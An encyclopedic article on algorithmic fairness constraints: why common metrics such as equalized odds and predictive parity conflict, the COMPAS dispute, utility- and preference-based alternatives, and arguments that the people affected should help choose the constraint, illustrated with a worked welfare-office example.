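# Public input and conflicting group interests in algorithmic fairness constraints

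## What is a fairness constraint, and why can no algorithm satisfy them all?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science, philosophy and law that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Courts, banks, hospitals and welfare offices use statistical models to predict who will reoffend, repay a loan, fall ill or make a mistake on a form. Such a model can be reasonably accurate on average while its mistakes fall mostly on one group. Researchers use a fairness metric to measure how differently an algorithm treats groups or individuals. A fairness constraint is a limit on this metric that the algorithm must meet while optimizing its main objective.

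Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics. Different constraints favour different groups, and proofs published in 2016 and 2017 showed that, outside a few special cases, no algorithm can satisfy the best-known ones together. Someone therefore has to choose among them, and some philosophers and computer scientists argue that the people affected should help choose.

### Scores, flags and errors

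Suppose a city pays a benefit to people on low incomes. Some applications contain serious errors, such as undeclared earnings, but the welfare office has too few staff to check every application. It trains a model on past applications to give each new one a score, which estimates the probability that it contains a serious error. The office "flags" every application that scores above a threshold and investigates it. Flagged applicants face questions, paperwork and delay.

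Write Y = 1 for an application that really contains a serious error and Y = 0 for one that does not. Write Ŷ = 1 for a flag and G for the applicant's group, which usually reflects a protected attribute: a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Four rates describe how the model performs in a group:

- The base rate, p = Pr(Y = 1), is the share of the group's applications that really contain a serious error.
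- The true positive rate, TPR = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of faulty applications that the model flags.
- The false positive rate, FPR = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of correct applications that the model wrongly flags.
- The positive predictive value, PPV = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), is the share of flagged applications that really are faulty.

The last two are easy to confuse. An FPR of 5% means that the model flags one in twenty correct applications, but most of its flags may still be mistaken if faulty applications are rare.

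Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the office to flag the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The corresponding metric is the difference between the two sides. An auditor can compute it without knowing which applications were faulty, and Bargh (2026) observes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to the condition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ, because a model that flagged exactly the faulty applications would flag one group more often.

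Equalized odds, the alternative that Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares people who are alike in the respect that the model predicts:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A weaker version requires only one of these equalities. Hardt and colleagues, writing about loans, proposed equal approval rates among people who would repay, which they named equal opportunity. When a flag leads to an investigation, the natural counterpart is equal false positive rates, because the people with the clearest complaint are those investigated despite submitting a correct application. Equalized odds requires reliable knowledge of who made errors, and an office that investigates only flagged applications lacks that knowledge for the rest.

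Predictive parity turns the condition around and asks that a flag mean the same thing in each group:

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

If 80% of flags in one group are justified and only 50% in the other, an investigator has good reason to treat flags from the two groups differently. Calibration within groups extends the idea of equal reliability from flags to the whole range of scores, so among applicants with a score of 0.3, about 30% in each group should have made a serious error.

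Individual fairness does without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants, near zero for people who are alike for the task at hand and near one for people who are very different. Let M(x) stand for the probabilities with which the system flags or passes applicant x, and let D measure the difference between two such sets of probabilities. The condition is

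D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

With the simplest choice of D, two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ in their chance of a flag by at most ten percentage points. Somebody still has to choose d, which means deciding which differences between applicants count. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is among the hardest parts of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Individual fairness also does not guarantee demographic parity, because the office may flag two groups at very different rates if their members lie far apart under d.

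### What a designer has to choose

Without any constraint, training aims at the model h with the lowest prediction error, err(h) = Pr(h(X) ≠ Y), where X stands for the information in the application. A constraint narrows the set of models from which training may pick. For false positive rates the problem becomes:

minimise err(h) subject to |FPR_a(h) − FPR_b(h)| ≤ c

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a general method for problems of this kind, with a list of limits in place of the single number c. The designer has to choose the metric, the groups it compares and the cap c. A cap of zero requires exact equality, while a cap of 0.05 allows a gap of five percentage points. A tighter cap can never lower the minimum error and will often raise it, so the designer must also decide how much accuracy to give up. The data don't determine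 any of these choices. Some official thresholds exist, such as the US "four-fifths rule" for hiring, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

Predictive parity does not fit the method's linear form, because it requires averaging over the flagged applicants, who change with every candidate model. A designer may impose several constraints at once, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that their guarantees become vacuous if the constraints contradict one another.

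### The identity behind the conflict

Such contradictions follow from counting. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The model correctly flags N × p × TPR of them and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongful ones, so

N × (1 − p) × FPR = N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by N × (1 − p) gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to prove her result:

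FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, half of the applications in group a and a fifth of those in group b contain serious errors, and the model has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups.

| | Group a | Group b |
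|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty applications (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged (TPR 0.8) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All flags (PPV 0.8) | 500 | 200 |
| Correct applications | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The model satisfies predictive parity and finds the same share of errors in both groups. Yet an applicant in group a who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group b.

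The office could close the gap by investigating more people in group b. To raise that group's false positive rate to 20% while keeping its true positive rate at 80%, it would have to flag 160 correct applications instead of 40. Equalized odds would then hold, but only half of the flags in group b would be justified, compared with 80% in group a, and the model's overall error rate would rise from 14% to 20%. If the constraint allowed a gap of five percentage points, the office would wrongly flag 120 people in group b, and the overall error rate would be 18%. The office could instead flag fewer people in group a. It would then wrongly flag fewer honest applicants but, unless the model improved, miss more of the group's incorrect applications.

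Moving a single threshold for everyone does not generally equalise error rates between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At any shared threshold, the model wrongly flags a larger share of the first group than of the second. Separate thresholds for each group can equalise the error rates, but this means treating some people with the same score differently.

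Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. The share of a group that the model flags equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their shares match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the model is as likely to flag a correct application as a faulty one. In the repaired example, the office flags 50% of group a and 32% of group b. Bargh therefore recommends examining the base rates before enforcing demographic parity. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that the same conflict arises between any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration.

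### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns flags, but giving officials the score itself and leaving the threshold to them does not avoid the conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can satisfy three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are calibration within groups, an equal average score across groups for people who have the predicted property, and an equal average score across groups for those who do not.

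If a score is calibrated within a group, its average over the group equals the base rate p, the share of applications that are faulty. Let u be the average score of correct applications and v the average score of faulty ones, and suppose both are the same in every group. Then (1 − p) × u + p × v = p, which rearranges to (1 − p) × u = p × (1 − v). In a group with a base rate of 50%, u = 1 − v, and in a group with a base rate of 20%, u = (1 − v)/4. Both equations hold only if u = 0 and v = 1, which means that every correct application scores zero and every faulty one scores one.

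The exceptions are of little practical use. No model can predict human affairs perfectly. When base rates are equal, an office can always satisfy the three conditions by giving everybody the same score. That score would be useless, but better solutions may exist. The identity also allows one further exception for flags. A model with a PPV of 1 in both groups never flags anyone wrongly, so both false positive rates are zero even if the model misses some errors. The theorem also applies to any other method of assigning scores, including a human official's judgement.

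### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their new arrests in the two years after scoring. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted defendants rated medium or high risk as flagged. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white ones as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

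Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, accused ProPublica of faulty statistics and found that COMPAS passed their test for calibration. So ProPublica relied on the two error rates that make up equalized odds, while the tool's defenders relied on predictive parity and calibration. Both sides' figures can be correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again, and Chouldechova pointed out that with base rates that far apart, a tool with predictive parity must have at least one error rate that differs between the groups.

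The identity also shows that the difference in base rates accounts for much of the disparity ProPublica found, but not all of it. If PPV and TPR had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The observed ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS correctly flagged a larger share of the black defendants who were later arrested than of the white defendants who were.

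In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Barenstein found a processing error in ProPublica's data that had inflated the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. A more serious problem is that the data count new arrests, which are an imperfect measure of new crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, part of the difference in base rates may reflect policing, which would distort any metric computed from arrests.

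### How much room approximate fairness leaves

Few organisations would insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues allowed a tolerance on each of several metrics and mapped the set of models that stay within all of them, which they call the fairness region. In practice, small tolerances can be enough to make such models feasible, especially when the models are accurate. This is consistent with the approximate version of their theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, in which the data must come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted violations shrink towards zero. The tolerance a given case needs depends on how far it is from both conditions.

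Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, made that dependence exact for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. They add up three weighted violations: miscalibration between the groups, the gap in average scores among people with the predicted property, and the same gap among people without it. The sum always equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread across the two outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin call this product the "total unfairness budget". In the welfare example, group a accounts for 71% of the faulty applications and 38% of the correct ones, so the measure of unevenness is 0.33. An intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one form to another, and one that lowers accuracy increases the total. When they ran standard fairness tools on the COMPAS data,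 the tools that reduced one violation tended to increase both another violation and the total. Violations in opposite directions can cancel in the sum, so a small total does not guarantee that each violation is small.

Better prediction therefore eases the conflict, and so would a smaller difference between base rates. The classic theorems treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) relaxes that assumption because people may change their behavior in response to the algorithm. Benefit applicants might fill in their forms more carefully if they expected an investigation, and a clearer form might reduce errors more. Until accuracy or base rates change, an office can only choose what kind of unfairness remains, and Elzayn and Goldin state that their mathematical identity does not determine which allocation is ethically appropriate.

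## Whose interests does each constraint serve?

When an office can only choose which kind of unfairness remains, it also chooses who will bear it. In *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, a tutorial for a conference on algorithmic fairness, Narayanan (2018) argued that the mathematical definitions are "laden with values and politics". One slide, which Stoyanovich adapts for a data science course in *DS-GA 3001.009*, matches metrics to stakeholders in the COMPAS case. The decision-maker wants to know what share of people labelled high-risk will reoffend, which is the positive predictive value. The defendant wants to know the chance of being wrongly labelled high-risk, which is the false positive rate. Society, according to the slide, wants to know whether the selected group is demographically balanced, at least when selection brings a benefit.

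The public also has an interest in the algorithm achieving its purpose. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong points out that if a court equalises error rates by releasing more high-risk defendants, other people face a greater risk of violent crime, and that people who value public safety might call such a constraint unfair in its own right. In the welfare example, the public has an equivalent interest in the city paying the right people the right amount.

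The first two pairings follow from how each metric groups people. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that error rates group people by the actual outcome, whereas predictive values group them by the decision, which is all the decision-maker knows at the time. Demographic parity fits cases where the people judged always prefer the same decision, as defendants prefer release. By that reasoning, applicants might also care about demographic parity, since few of them want an investigation even if their form is wrong.

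Meeting a constraint may also fail to serve the interest it is named after. An applicant in group a wants a low false positive rate for group a, and an investigator wants reliable flags. But a constraint limits only the difference between two groups' rates, and an office can shrink that difference without improving anybody's position.

### Moving one group's threshold

Suppose the welfare office raises the threshold for group a alone until its false positive rate falls from 20% to 5%, matching group b's. Suppose this also lowers group a's true positive rate from 80% to 50%.

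| | Group a before | Group a after | Group b (unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 25 | 40 |
| Errors detected | 400 | 250 | 160 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 250 | 40 |
| All flags | 500 | 275 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 91% | 80% |

The people who benefit most clearly are the 75 in group a who filled in the form correctly and now avoid an investigation. Another 150 people in the group avoid one despite a serious error. The office carries out 225 fewer investigations but detects 150 fewer errors, so it gains only if an investigation costs more than two thirds of what a detected error is worth. Taxpayers pay for any overpayments that the office now misses.

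The false positive rates are now equal, but predictive parity no longer holds, because 91% of the flags in group a are justified and 80% of those in group b. Equalized odds still fails, because an applicant who made a serious error has an 80% chance of being investigated in group b and a 50% chance in group a. Nobody in group b is worse off than before, but some of its members have a new reason to complain.

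The office could have reached the same equality by wrongly flagging 120 more people in group b, as in the repair described earlier. That would leave 260 people wrongly flagged across the two groups, while raising group a's threshold leaves 65. Both options satisfy a constraint that limits only the gap between the groups.

### Conflicts between groups, with the agency and inside a group

The staff budget determines whether groups a and b are in conflict here. If the office does less checking overall, group a's gain does not directly harm group b. If it must keep its investigators busy and sends them to group b, people there will face more checks because group a faces fewer.

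The conflict between the office and the people it judges arises instead because they disagree about how many wrongful flags are worth accepting to find another error. At the original threshold, the office accepted 75 additional wrongful flags in group a to detect 150 additional errors. Those 75 investigations wasted the time of both staff and applicants, but the applicants benefited from the detected errors only as taxpayers.

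Within group a, a constraint on false positive rates counts only people with correct applications. People with faulty applications may also have a stake, but their interests can conflict. Someone who hid earnings gains from a missed error, whereas someone who misread a question might prefer an early correction to a demand for repayment two years later. Honest applicants' stakes also differ, because a month's delay is a nuisance to someone with savings, but someone without savings may lose their home.

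Narayanan (2025) takes up this problem in a later essay, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Two students may have the same predicted risk of dropping out of college, one because of academic difficulties and the other because of plans to start a company. Counselling would help the first much more, but predictive models are commonly built on the assumption that it would help both equally. Narayanan adds that decisions also affect third parties. For example, imprisonment burdens the communities that many prisoners come from. The usual fairness metrics leave out both the differences in benefit and the effects on third parties, and Narayanan argues that these metrics have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

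Even with complete knowledge of everyone's welfare, an office would have to decide which differences matter. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, distinguishes three principles that institutions use to allocate scarce goods: give to those who are worst off beforehand, to those who will be best off afterwards, or to those who gain most. Suppose the welfare office has one adviser, who can help only one applicant. That help would raise the first applicant's welfare from 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale, the second's from 4 to 8 and the third's from 8 to 9. The first applicant is worst off beforehand, the third would be best off afterwards and the second would gain most, so each principle leads to a different choice. If all three applicants belong to group a, the group's selection rate is the same whichever one the office chooses.

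### A utility function for each party

One response is to replace the metrics with direct estimates of what each party gains and loses. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, give the decision-maker one utility function and each group of decision subjects another. Let d be the decision, y the true outcome, and C(d, y) the value to a party of that combination. Then:

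U_office = Σ C_office(d, y) × Pr(d, y)

U_group = Σ C_group(d, y) × Pr(d, y | group)

A social planner, standing in for a regulator, compares the groups' utilities. An egalitarian planner wants the smallest difference between them. A Rawlsian planner, named after the philosopher John Rawls, wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible.

In the welfare example, suppose a wrongful flag lowers an applicant's utility by one unit and nothing else affects utility. Average utility is then −0.10 in group a and −0.04 in group b. Tightening group a's threshold changes these to −0.025 and −0.04, which both planners prefer. Investigating more of group b instead gives −0.10 and −0.16. Neither planner would call this an improvement, because the gap is as large as before and the worst-off group is worse off. The model therefore distinguishes between two changes that are equivalent under a constraint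 on false positive rates.

However, the answer depends on the constants. If every flag, justified or not, lowers the applicant's utility by one unit, the original utilities are −0.50 and −0.20, and investigating more of group b changes them to −0.50 and −0.32. The egalitarian planner now counts the extra investigations as progress because they shrink the gap, even though they make 120 honest people worse off and nobody better off. The Rawlsian planner is indifferent.

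Gupta and colleagues train a model to predict outcomes, freeze it, and test many rules for turning its scores into decisions. They keep the rules on the Pareto front, where neither the decision-maker nor the planner can do better without the other doing worse. Stakeholders are supposed to see these options before choosing one, so the planner does not have to fix a constraint in advance. In the German Credit dataset, a lender that could use separate rules for each group kept about 98% of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian measure, but lost more than a quarter when all inequality was removed under the egalitarian measure.

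Gupta and colleagues ran the method on two synthetic datasets, two real credit datasets and one of hospital patients with sepsis. They also tried randomized rules, under which the probability of approval rises gradually with the score instead of jumping at a threshold. They scored each menu by how much of the area between a poor reference point and an ideal one it covered. For a single egalitarian rule applied to everyone in the Home Credit data, randomization raised coverage from 2% to 31% in training. Under the Rawlsian measure, it made almost no difference in any dataset. Coverage was sometimes lower on new cases. For a single egalitarian rule in the sepsis data, it fell from at least 97% in training to 16% in testing, so stakeholders could choose a compromise that the system would later fail to deliver.

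The researchers set the utility constants themselves. They argue that the general pattern of their results depends on structural features, such as whether the decision-maker and the subjects gain from the same outcomes, rather than on exact values. When they gave women a larger benefit from a repaid loan in the German data, the pattern held. But whether two parties gain from the same outcomes is also a claim about their interests, and the rule a planner picks does depend on the exact values. The constants also apply to whole groups, so the applicant with savings counts the same as the one without. Gupta and colleagues concede that the utilities may be contested or badly estimated, and recommend participatory design and testing how much the results change with the assumptions.

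### Unequal treatment that a group prefers

Preference-based fairness starts from the idea that a group may not object to different treatment if it does better that way. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an invented case in which one feature predicts well for women and another for men. The most accurate rule that ignores sex rejects every man. Separate rules for men and women are more accurate and accept more men.

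Write B_g(r) for the share of group g that receives the beneficial outcome under rule r. Zafar and colleagues define two conditions. "Preferred treatment" requires that no group would do better under another group's rule:

B_a(r_a) ≥ B_a(r_b) and B_b(r_b) ≥ B_b(r_a)

The condition adapts the economists' test of envy-freeness, under which nobody would swap their share for another person's. "Preferred impact" requires every group to do at least as well as it would under a chosen rule r′ that gives all groups equal benefits:

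B_g(r) ≥ B_g(r′) for every group g

Both conditions can preserve a good deal of accuracy. On synthetic data, the rule with equal benefits was right 57% of the time, a preferred-impact rule 76% and a preferred-treatment rule 87%. The preferred-treatment rule gave the beneficial outcome to 20% of one group and 84% of the other. It still met the condition because only 17% of the first group would have received that outcome under the other group's rule. On three real datasets, preferred-treatment rules were almost as accurate as unconstrained ones. On one of these, an income dataset, imposing both conditions together did slightly worse than parity.

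In the welfare example, preferred treatment rules out the tighter threshold for group a. If the office began with one threshold on one score, both groups had the same rule, so neither could prefer the other's. After the change, group a's threshold would flag fewer people in group b than group b's own threshold does, so group b would prefer group a's. The same holds whenever two groups have different thresholds on a common score and some members score between them. Preferred treatment therefore allows separate rules mainly when they use different information, as in the invented case.

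Whether an arrangement satisfies preferred impact depends on which equal rule it is compared with. If the benefit is the share of correct applications that the office leaves alone, the original arrangement gave 80% to group a and 95% to group b. It passes against a rule that leaves 80% alone in both groups, since group b gains and group a loses nothing, but fails against a rule that leaves 95% alone in both, since group a does worse. Whoever picks the equal rule therefore decides whether group a "prefers" the inequality.

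Zafar and colleagues assume that a group prefers whichever rule gives it the most beneficial outcomes, but no member of either group has expressed a preference. The designer decides which outcomes are beneficial. In the income dataset, Zafar and colleagues treat a prediction that someone earns more than $50,000 as the benefit. They acknowledge that individuals may disagree with what suits their group as a whole. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) repeats that objection and cites an argument that freedom from envy is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. The group with a 20% success rate, for example, might reasonably object to both rules.

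Later work moved from groups to individuals. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) uses envy-freeness instead of the measure of distance between people that Dwork and colleagues needed. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) keeps that measure but also accounts for each person's preferences. Using individual preferences addresses disagreement within a group but requires far more information. Das observes that allocation research tends to assume the decision-maker already knows enough about each individual or can find out.

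Asking people sometimes produces a very different estimate. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson in which respondents chose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Their answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who pose such a risk. The questions were hypothetical, and other methods might give different values. But a designer who had guessed the harm of a wrongful detention could have set the risk threshold for detention far too low.

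## Should the people affected help choose the constraint?

In work published in 2020, Wong argues that the people affected should have a say in choosing the constraint. A welfare office would not give applicants that say if it asked them how much a wrongful investigation would harm them, fed the answers into a calculation and kept the decision to itself. Wong is arguing against the "technical view", Wong's term for the approach in which researchers take some definition of fairness as given and look for the best way to build it into an algorithm.

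### Wong's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People reasonably disagree about what fairness requires of an algorithm.
2. No algorithm can satisfy all the constraints they favour, and a constraint often costs some accuracy.
3. Whichever constraint an organisation adopts will favour some stakeholders' interests over others'.
4. In a democratic society, people whom a decision significantly affects ought to have a say in it, directly or indirectly.
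5. The choice of constraint is therefore a political decision, and the people affected ought to have a say in it.

A better model could not have settled the COMPAS dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what "better" meant. Wong doubts that anti-discrimination law can provide an agreed standard, because legislation changes slowly and existing law may not cover algorithms that sort people by patterns that match no protected attribute.

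The impossibility results suggest that further research will not end the disagreement, because any constraint an office adopts will violate another defensible one. Wong concedes that this does not conclusively refute the technical view. A trade-off also does not make a decision political by itself. Engineers weigh cost against strength whenever they design a bridge, and few people want the public to vote on those choices. Wong's case also depends on the claim that different constraints place the losses on different people.

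If the welfare office asked people only to choose a metric, they would not know whether it planned to equalise false positive rates by investigating fewer honest applicants in group a or more in group b. Which interests the office favours depends on the whole rule, including each group's threshold and the number of errors the office will miss.

Wong draws on two ideas to explain why the people affected should have a say. The first is that imposing a significant risk on people without their consent is wrong, other things being equal. This idea is not enough on its own, because every option in the welfare example exposes somebody to a wrongful investigation or an undetected error, so requiring everyone's consent would rule them all out. Wong acknowledges that philosophers have questioned the use of consent in such cases, and offers it only as an example of the ethical questions that arise.

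The fourth premise comes from the second idea, the all-affected principle, which Wong takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl. The word "indirectly" allows many arrangements. For example, an elected city council that debated the constraint would include many applicants indirectly, as voters, along with the taxpayers who fund the benefit. The principle does not specify how much weight each party should get, and Wong leaves open whether non-citizens should take part. So the argument gives good reason to think that engineers should not settle the constraint alone, but it does not show that the people affected should have the final decision.

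The published version's wording fits this modest reading. In the manuscript's abstract, Wong called for "democratic communication" to settle questions of fairness, but in the 2020 abstract asked only that they "be resolved politically". Both versions nevertheless recommend the same deliberative procedure.

### A procedure from healthcare rationing

That procedure is accountability for reasonableness, which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed in the 1990s for decisions about which treatments a health plan or public authority will pay for. Even the wealthiest countries cannot meet every reasonable claim to healthcare while also meeting claims to education and other goods. People disagree about where to set the limits, and principles of justice are too general to settle particular cases. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked instead when a patient who is denied coverage has sufficient reason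 to accept the denial as legitimate and fair. They proposed four conditions on the decision process, and a process that meets them determines what counts as a fair outcome.

Wong finds the same problem in algorithmic fairness. Health systems cannot satisfy every reasonable claim because resources are finite, and algorithms cannot because the constraints conflict mathematically. Someone must still decide which claims to satisfy, and in both fields that is often a private organisation that answers first to its shareholders. Openness is more important for algorithms because an applicant under investigation cannot tell whether a different constraint would have spared her, whereas a patient knows which treatment the plan refused.

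Suppose the welfare office investigates 20% of correct applications in group a and 5% in group b, and proposes to raise the threshold for group a so that both rates are 5%. The four conditions would apply as follows.

Publicity requires the office to publish the decision and its reasons. Wong adds that the choice of a constraint is illegitimate unless the organisation explains in non-technical language what the algorithm does to each group. The office would have to tell residents that 75 fewer honest applicants in group a will face an investigation, that it will miss 150 more faulty applications, and that a faulty application will have a 50% chance of detection in group a and an 80% chance in group b. Announcing that the model "satisfies a false positive rate constraint" would not be enough.

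The relevance condition requires reasons that "fair-minded" people, who want terms of cooperation they can justify to one another, would accept as relevant. The office could argue that honest applicants should face the same risk in both groups. An opponent could reply that a flag should be equally reliable evidence in both groups, which is also a relevant reason. It would not be relevant that the supplier's software offers only one metric. Daniels recommends including a broad range of affected stakeholders to test whether reasons are relevant. Participants therefore test the decision-maker's reasons, but none of the four conditions gives them the power to decide.

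The revision and appeals condition requires a way to challenge the rule and to change it in light of new evidence or arguments. A right to contest one's own investigation would not be enough, because a successful appeal would leave the threshold unchanged. If a random check of applications showed that the office had overestimated the share of faulty ones in group a, the office would have to reopen the decision. Wong considers revision especially urgent for algorithms because their use in high-stakes decisions is so recent. Appeals also give people missed by the original consultation a chance to be heard.

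Regulation means that a public body enforces the other three conditions. Wong mainly has private companies in mind, but a city's auditor or ombudsman could enforce them at the welfare office.

### Full acceptability

Relevance has attracted the most criticism, because Daniels and Sabin never define "fair-minded". They compare fair-minded people to footballers who accept the rules because the rules promote the game, but this is little help when people dispute whether a reason is relevant. Suppose an official argues that the office should check group a more closely because that group's errors tend to be larger. Some people would call this a relevant fact and others a prejudice, and each side could think itself fair-minded.

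Wong therefore considers a replacement, full acceptability, which Badano (2018) proposed in *If you're a Rawlsian, how come you're so close to utilitarianism*, a critique of Daniels's theory. It requires decision-makers to strive for rationales that every reasonable person can accept. Reasonable people, in this sense, are also committed to decisions that everyone with the same commitment can accept. Since any limit creates losers, decision-makers will rarely find an option that pleases everybody. When none does, they should settle for the one most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable.

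The test compares individuals' claims, and impersonal reasons, such as society's overall efficiency, cannot override the claims of the most vulnerable. The welfare office could not defend the original thresholds just by adding up small savings for many taxpayers. It would have to look for the person with the strongest complaint under each option.

That search does not always produce a clear answer. If the office compares the risks people face beforehand, the tighter threshold does well, because it lowers the highest risk to any honest applicant from 20% to 5%. If it compares what happens to people afterwards, the worst complaint is equally strong under either rule, because somebody without savings may lose their home after a wrongful investigation. Applicants who made honest mistakes might also prefer an early correction, which would favour the lower threshold. Wong acknowledges that full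 acceptability contains no standard for deciding between such claims. It does narrow the reasons that count and direct attention to the people who stand to lose most.

An official could try to apply the test alone, and would need other people only to the extent that the official misjudged their claims. The detention survey that Narayanan describes suggests that such misjudgements could be large. Wong also worries that both versions of the condition may favour people who are good at argument, and that full acceptability may suppress differences because it treats consensus as important. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted democratic discussion to include narrative and rhetoric as well as argument, and Wong suggests exploring this as a remedy. An applicant could then contribute to the decision by describing what an investigation had done to her family, even if she never stated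 a principle.

### Public reason

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) defines an organisation as accountable to the people it makes decisions about if it must justify its conduct to them and may face a sanction when they find the justification inadequate. Suppose a bank refuses a customer a loan and explains its scoring model, but the customer rejects the explanation. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, but if the customer's do, anyone with unusual views could successfully object to even the most accurate and responsible system.

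To address such conflicts, Binns turns to public reason, an idea associated with John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. It requires people who make rules for others to justify them by principles that all reasonable members of society can share. The requirement applies to both decision-makers and the people affected. A rental agency could not defend a tenant score that reproduced landlords' religious prejudices from old data. If the agency removed the prejudice, tenants of the religion that landlords used to favour could not reasonably object to losing their advantage.

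Public reason is more useful for ruling out bad reasons than for choosing between good ones. Equal risk for honest applicants and equal reliability of flags can both be defended on grounds of equality, and a reasonable person could put either first. The welfare office could therefore justify whichever constraint it preferred in publicly acceptable terms.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, raises a different objection, that citizens become passive recipients with too little room to act politically if a rational standard beyond political dispute determines whether a justification succeeds. Pamuk would have officials defend the system as a whole, including the metric it optimises, how they trained it and the burdens it places on different groups. Citizens would then judge that defence by standards they set through politics.

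Pamuk's example is the algorithm that the UK government used to predict A-level grades, which decide many university places, after the pandemic forced it to cancel the exams. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools saw the largest reductions. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve the past distribution of grades, so the public could connect those aims to the results. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. According to Pamuk, the algorithm broke no law, but people condemned it because it once again favoured private schools over state schools.

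This form of accountability works only after the event, as Pamuk recognises, and full democratisation would also need public input at the design stage. The A-level students would have gained more from a debate about the government's targets before it issued the grades.

### Domination and structural injustice

A defender of expert choice could accept all these demands for justification and still ask why anyone else should take part if the experts choose well. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), which concerns the choice of values for AI systems in general, distinguishes two kinds of answer. An instrumental answer is that leaving the choice to experts has worse consequences, such as deeper inequality. A non-instrumental answer is that imposing values on people is wrong whatever the consequences. If experts turned out to choose better, the instrumental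 case would fail, and participation would need a non-instrumental justification.

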